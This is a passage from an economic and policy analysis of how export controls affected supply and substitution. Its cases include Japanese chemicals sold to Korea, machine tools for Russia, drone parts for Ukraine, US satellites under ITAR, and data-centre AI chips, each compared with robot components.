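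| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, before | Imports from Japan in July 2019 (earlier average = 100) | Average over 18 months | Japan's share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 192 | 110 | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 109 | 83 | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 17 | 12 | 10.9% |

Kim attributes the pattern to how much buyers depended on Japan at the start. Chipmakers that had almost no other source of photoresist stockpiled it, while buyers of hydrogen fluoride already had other suppliers and moved their orders to them.

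That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Japan did not treat the three chemicals alike. Kim writes that Japan applied no restrictions in practice. But Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reports that officials demanded extra documents for liquid hydrogen fluoride, of a kind meant for countries under a United Nations arms embargo, and approved no shipments until November. For factories, the four-month wait for a licence had the same effect as a ban, so some of the collapse in hydrogen fluoride imports was involuntary.

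Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found a similar split using difference-in-differences and related methods. They estimate that the controls cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 percent, with no comparable fall for the other two chemicals. They conclude that South Korea shifted its purchases to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. The shift to Belgium overstates the move away from Japanese firms, since Kim found that Samsung had bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian supplier owned by the Japanese company JSR. Production that Japanese companies moved to their South Korean subsidiaries would also look like local substitution in the trade data.

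Prices help explain why photoresist was so hard to replace. In 2018 South Korea paid about $150 a kilogram for the Japanese product and $116 for the American one, but less than $6 for photoresist from China, Belgium or Singapore, which was presumably a much simpler grade. A leading Japanese maker said that developing a new resist takes up to two years, according to the Taipei Times (2019). If Japan had refused to sell photoresist, the delay might have been that long or longer.

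Reports conflict on South Korea's progress in making its own chemicals. Kwon's *Nikkei*, a 2021 article for the Korean outlet Asia Economy, relays a Japanese newspaper's finding that local production had advanced and Japanese suppliers had suffered. According to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*, the same newspaper found a year later that progress had stalled and imports from Japan were rising again. Both findings could be true, since a factory can learn to purify an acid long before it can make an advanced photoresist.

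The controls therefore delayed one of the three chemicals by about four months and made South Korean chipmakers pay for larger stocks and new suppliers. The trade estimates are fairly firm, although customs codes group high-purity chemicals with cheaper ones. The effect on chip production is much less certain. Among robot parts, strain wave gears look more like hydrogen fluoride, because Chinese factories already make them in bulk. Roller screws are closer to photoresist, though robot designers can sometimes do without them.

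### Machine tools for Russia

Russia depended heavily on foreign computer-controlled machine tools when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the EU, Japan and other suppliers then restricted sales, but China filled much of the gap. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing Russian customs declarations, that monthly Chinese deliveries of these machines had risen from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. China's share of Russia's imports of them rose from 12 percent to 57 percent.

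Russia thus replaced much of the lost volume within about 17 months. But a few large orders can distort a single month's figures, and trade value is a poor measure of what a machine can do. Russian arms factories kept looking for Western and Taiwanese machines through intermediaries, which suggests they found Chinese ones worse for the most demanding work, such as cutting turbine blades.

Machine tools last a long time, so Russian factories could keep using the Western ones they already owned, which makes the effect of export controls harder to see. Russian missile production grew after 2022, but it might have grown faster with free access to Western suppliers.

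A reasonable guess is that the controls delayed purchases of ordinary machine tools by about a year and of the most precise ones by considerably longer. Trade data provide some support for the first estimate, but the second is mostly inference. No good public estimate exists of the added cost for machine tools alone. The average premium Russia pays across all the allies' priority goods is a poor guide, because much of that trade is in chips and other electronics.

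### Chinese drone parts and Ukraine

In September 2023 China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras and radios. By December 2024 Chinese manufacturers were also limiting sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers (the circuit boards that keep drones stable by adjusting the speed of each motor) to American and European buyers, according to Bloomberg.

Ukraine had built its drone industry largely on these parts. In March 2025, 18 months after the first Chinese rules took effect, the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million such drones that year, so the batch equalled about two hours of purchases. It showed that Ukrainian firms could make the parts, but not that they could yet replace Chinese suppliers.

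The substitution was also only partial. Ukrainian motors still need rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China, and Ukrainian flight controllers need imported microchips. Local firms assemble thermal cameras around imported sensors. If China cut off magnets as well as motors, Ukraine's new motor factories would soon struggle to keep producing.

Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan, had a more sudden shortage. In October 2024 China sanctioned the company and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and said it expected no new supplier until the following spring. That implies a disruption of about six months for a part that several companies outside China make.

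The controls probably raised the cost of a drone only modestly. If a $450 drone uses four $15 motors, and locally made motors cost 50 percent more, the drone costs $30 more, an increase of about 7 percent. That matters to an army that buys millions of drones, but it would hardly stop the army from buying them.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want orders or public support. Demand also grew so fast that Ukraine would probably have started making motors and flight controllers even without Chinese restrictions. Parts continued to arrive through traders. The Chinese rules may have sped up Ukraine's shift to its own parts more than they slowed its drone production.

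### What controls cost the exporter

The best-documented dispute over the cost of controls concerns American satellites. In 1999, after American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's stricter arms rules, known as ITAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reports that the American share of world satellite-making revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. European manufacturers began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. In Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, called the market share "permanently lost".

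Two years later the American share was 69 percent, higher than before the change, with the strict rules still in force. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) uses this recovery to argue that critics had exaggerated the damage. The timing of the earlier fall also weakens the critics' case. Companies record a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites counted in 2002 would have been ordered before the rules changed or soon afterwards. The first ITAR-free satellite was not counted until it launched in April 2005, after nearly all of the fall. The dot-com crash better explains much of the fall, because it bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar and led another American company to cancel a large constellation.

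The recovery doesn't show that the controls were harmless. Hoffner concedes that the American share might have been higher still without them, and a few expensive launches can change one year's figure a lot. The controls also seem to have hurt parts makers more than the market share for whole satellites suggests. In the bureau's survey, 257 organisations said that US controls had led foreign customers to avoid American parts or design them out. One company turned down a Canadian order for satellite magnets because it could not tell whether the rules covered them. The bureau asked specifically about harm, so its survey probably attracted complaints, but many of the examples are detailed enough to be believable.

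Estimates of lost sales also vary. The bureau estimated an average of $588 million a year in 2003–2006 and a total of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–2012. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports an industry association's estimate of $20.8 billion for 1999–2009, which is about $2 billion a year. Hoffner reports that the 2003–2006 losses equalled about 1 percent of American space revenue but 17 percent of foreign sales. A loss of several hundred million dollars a year seems credible. The controls probably caused only a minor part of the fall in market share. Hoffner says their effect on China's own space industry still needs research.

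In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could leave the arms list without harming national security, SpaceNews reported. Control over their export returned to the Commerce Department in 2014, but the ban on sales to China stayed.

Economists have measured what more recent controls cost the companies that had to stop selling. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers appeared on US restriction lists, such as the Entity List, with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected when the government announced a listing. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all of them together $130 billion.

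This sum is what investors expected the suppliers to lose, not a count of cancelled orders. But the suppliers' accounts also show lower revenue, profits and employment than at similar firms. In the three years after a listing, they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. They also stopped selling to some unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

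The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They took on new Chinese suppliers, and revenue grew at foreign suppliers not covered by the American rules. Crosignani and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of the security gained, so their results cannot show whether the controls were worthwhile. The results do suggest that a control on widely available goods can move business from American suppliers to Chinese ones fairly quickly.

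Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence of the expected effect on total trade. They matched controlled American products to customs codes and compared exports to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. Both results can be right, because a listing can end one supplier's sales to one customer while other Chinese companies keep buying the same product. Customs codes also cover many goods that need no licence, which would hide a fall in exports of the few that do.

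### Data-centre chips

Of past export controls, those on data-centre chips are the most likely to have had a large and lasting effect. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison is weak evidence of the gap between the countries, since China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres, but estimates of chip production show an even wider gap.

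Much of that gap comes from the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of roughly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing per gigabyte to widen to nine times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

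The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. These estimates imply that Huawei makes less than 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, well below the 4 percent that Rush Doshi cited to Congress as the ceiling for 2026. The higher figure may include chips made with stockpiled or foreign memory.

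Export controls explain only part of China's shortfall in AI chips. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's chips, and Chinese factories could have bought better equipment. But Huawei would still have trailed Nvidia, and Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying the American chips they were allowed to have. The best way to estimate the delay is to look at how much China would gain if the controls were relaxed. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Withholding them would therefore deprive China of computing power equal to at least two or three years of its own production, if it had no other source.

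The effect on AI models has been much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more total computing power. By December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Developers can partly make up for scarce chips by using better methods, renting computing power abroad or training on stronger models' outputs. The shortage probably matters more for how many people and software agents China can serve at once. A small shortage of robot gears should not delay an army's robots by years if a large gap in computing power delays AI models by only months.

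Chips have several features that make a shortage last, and robot parts, small processors and datasets mostly lack them.

| Feature of data-centre chips | Robot joints and gears | Edge processors and cameras | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production step has almost no alternative supplier | only for magnets, which China controls | weak, since older factories can make adequate chips | no |
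| The user needs huge quantities | no, a robot dog needs about 12 joints | no, one processor per drone | sometimes, but copies cost nothing |
| Last year's product soon falls behind | no | slowly | yes for language models, less for robots |
| Software ties users to one maker | hardly | partly | no |

Smuggling is much less useful to an AI laboratory than to a drone maker because the laboratory needs so many chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and that the number could rise to millions by 2030. A thousand smuggled chips would therefore cover only a small part of one training run, whereas the same number of Jetson modules is enough for 1,000 drones.

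Data-centre chips also improve so quickly that a country has to keep improving its own just to stay the same distance behind. A Chinese chip that matches Nvidia's product of three years ago is still a poor choice for training a leading model. Strain wave gears improve more slowly, so one that matches the best Japanese gear of three years ago is still a good gear, and the control stops working once the target country can make it.

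Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, so developers lose time even when the hardware is adequate. A robot maker switching from Nvidia's edge modules faces a milder version of this problem, whereas one changing gear suppliers has to check the dimensions and torque and perhaps redesign a bracket.
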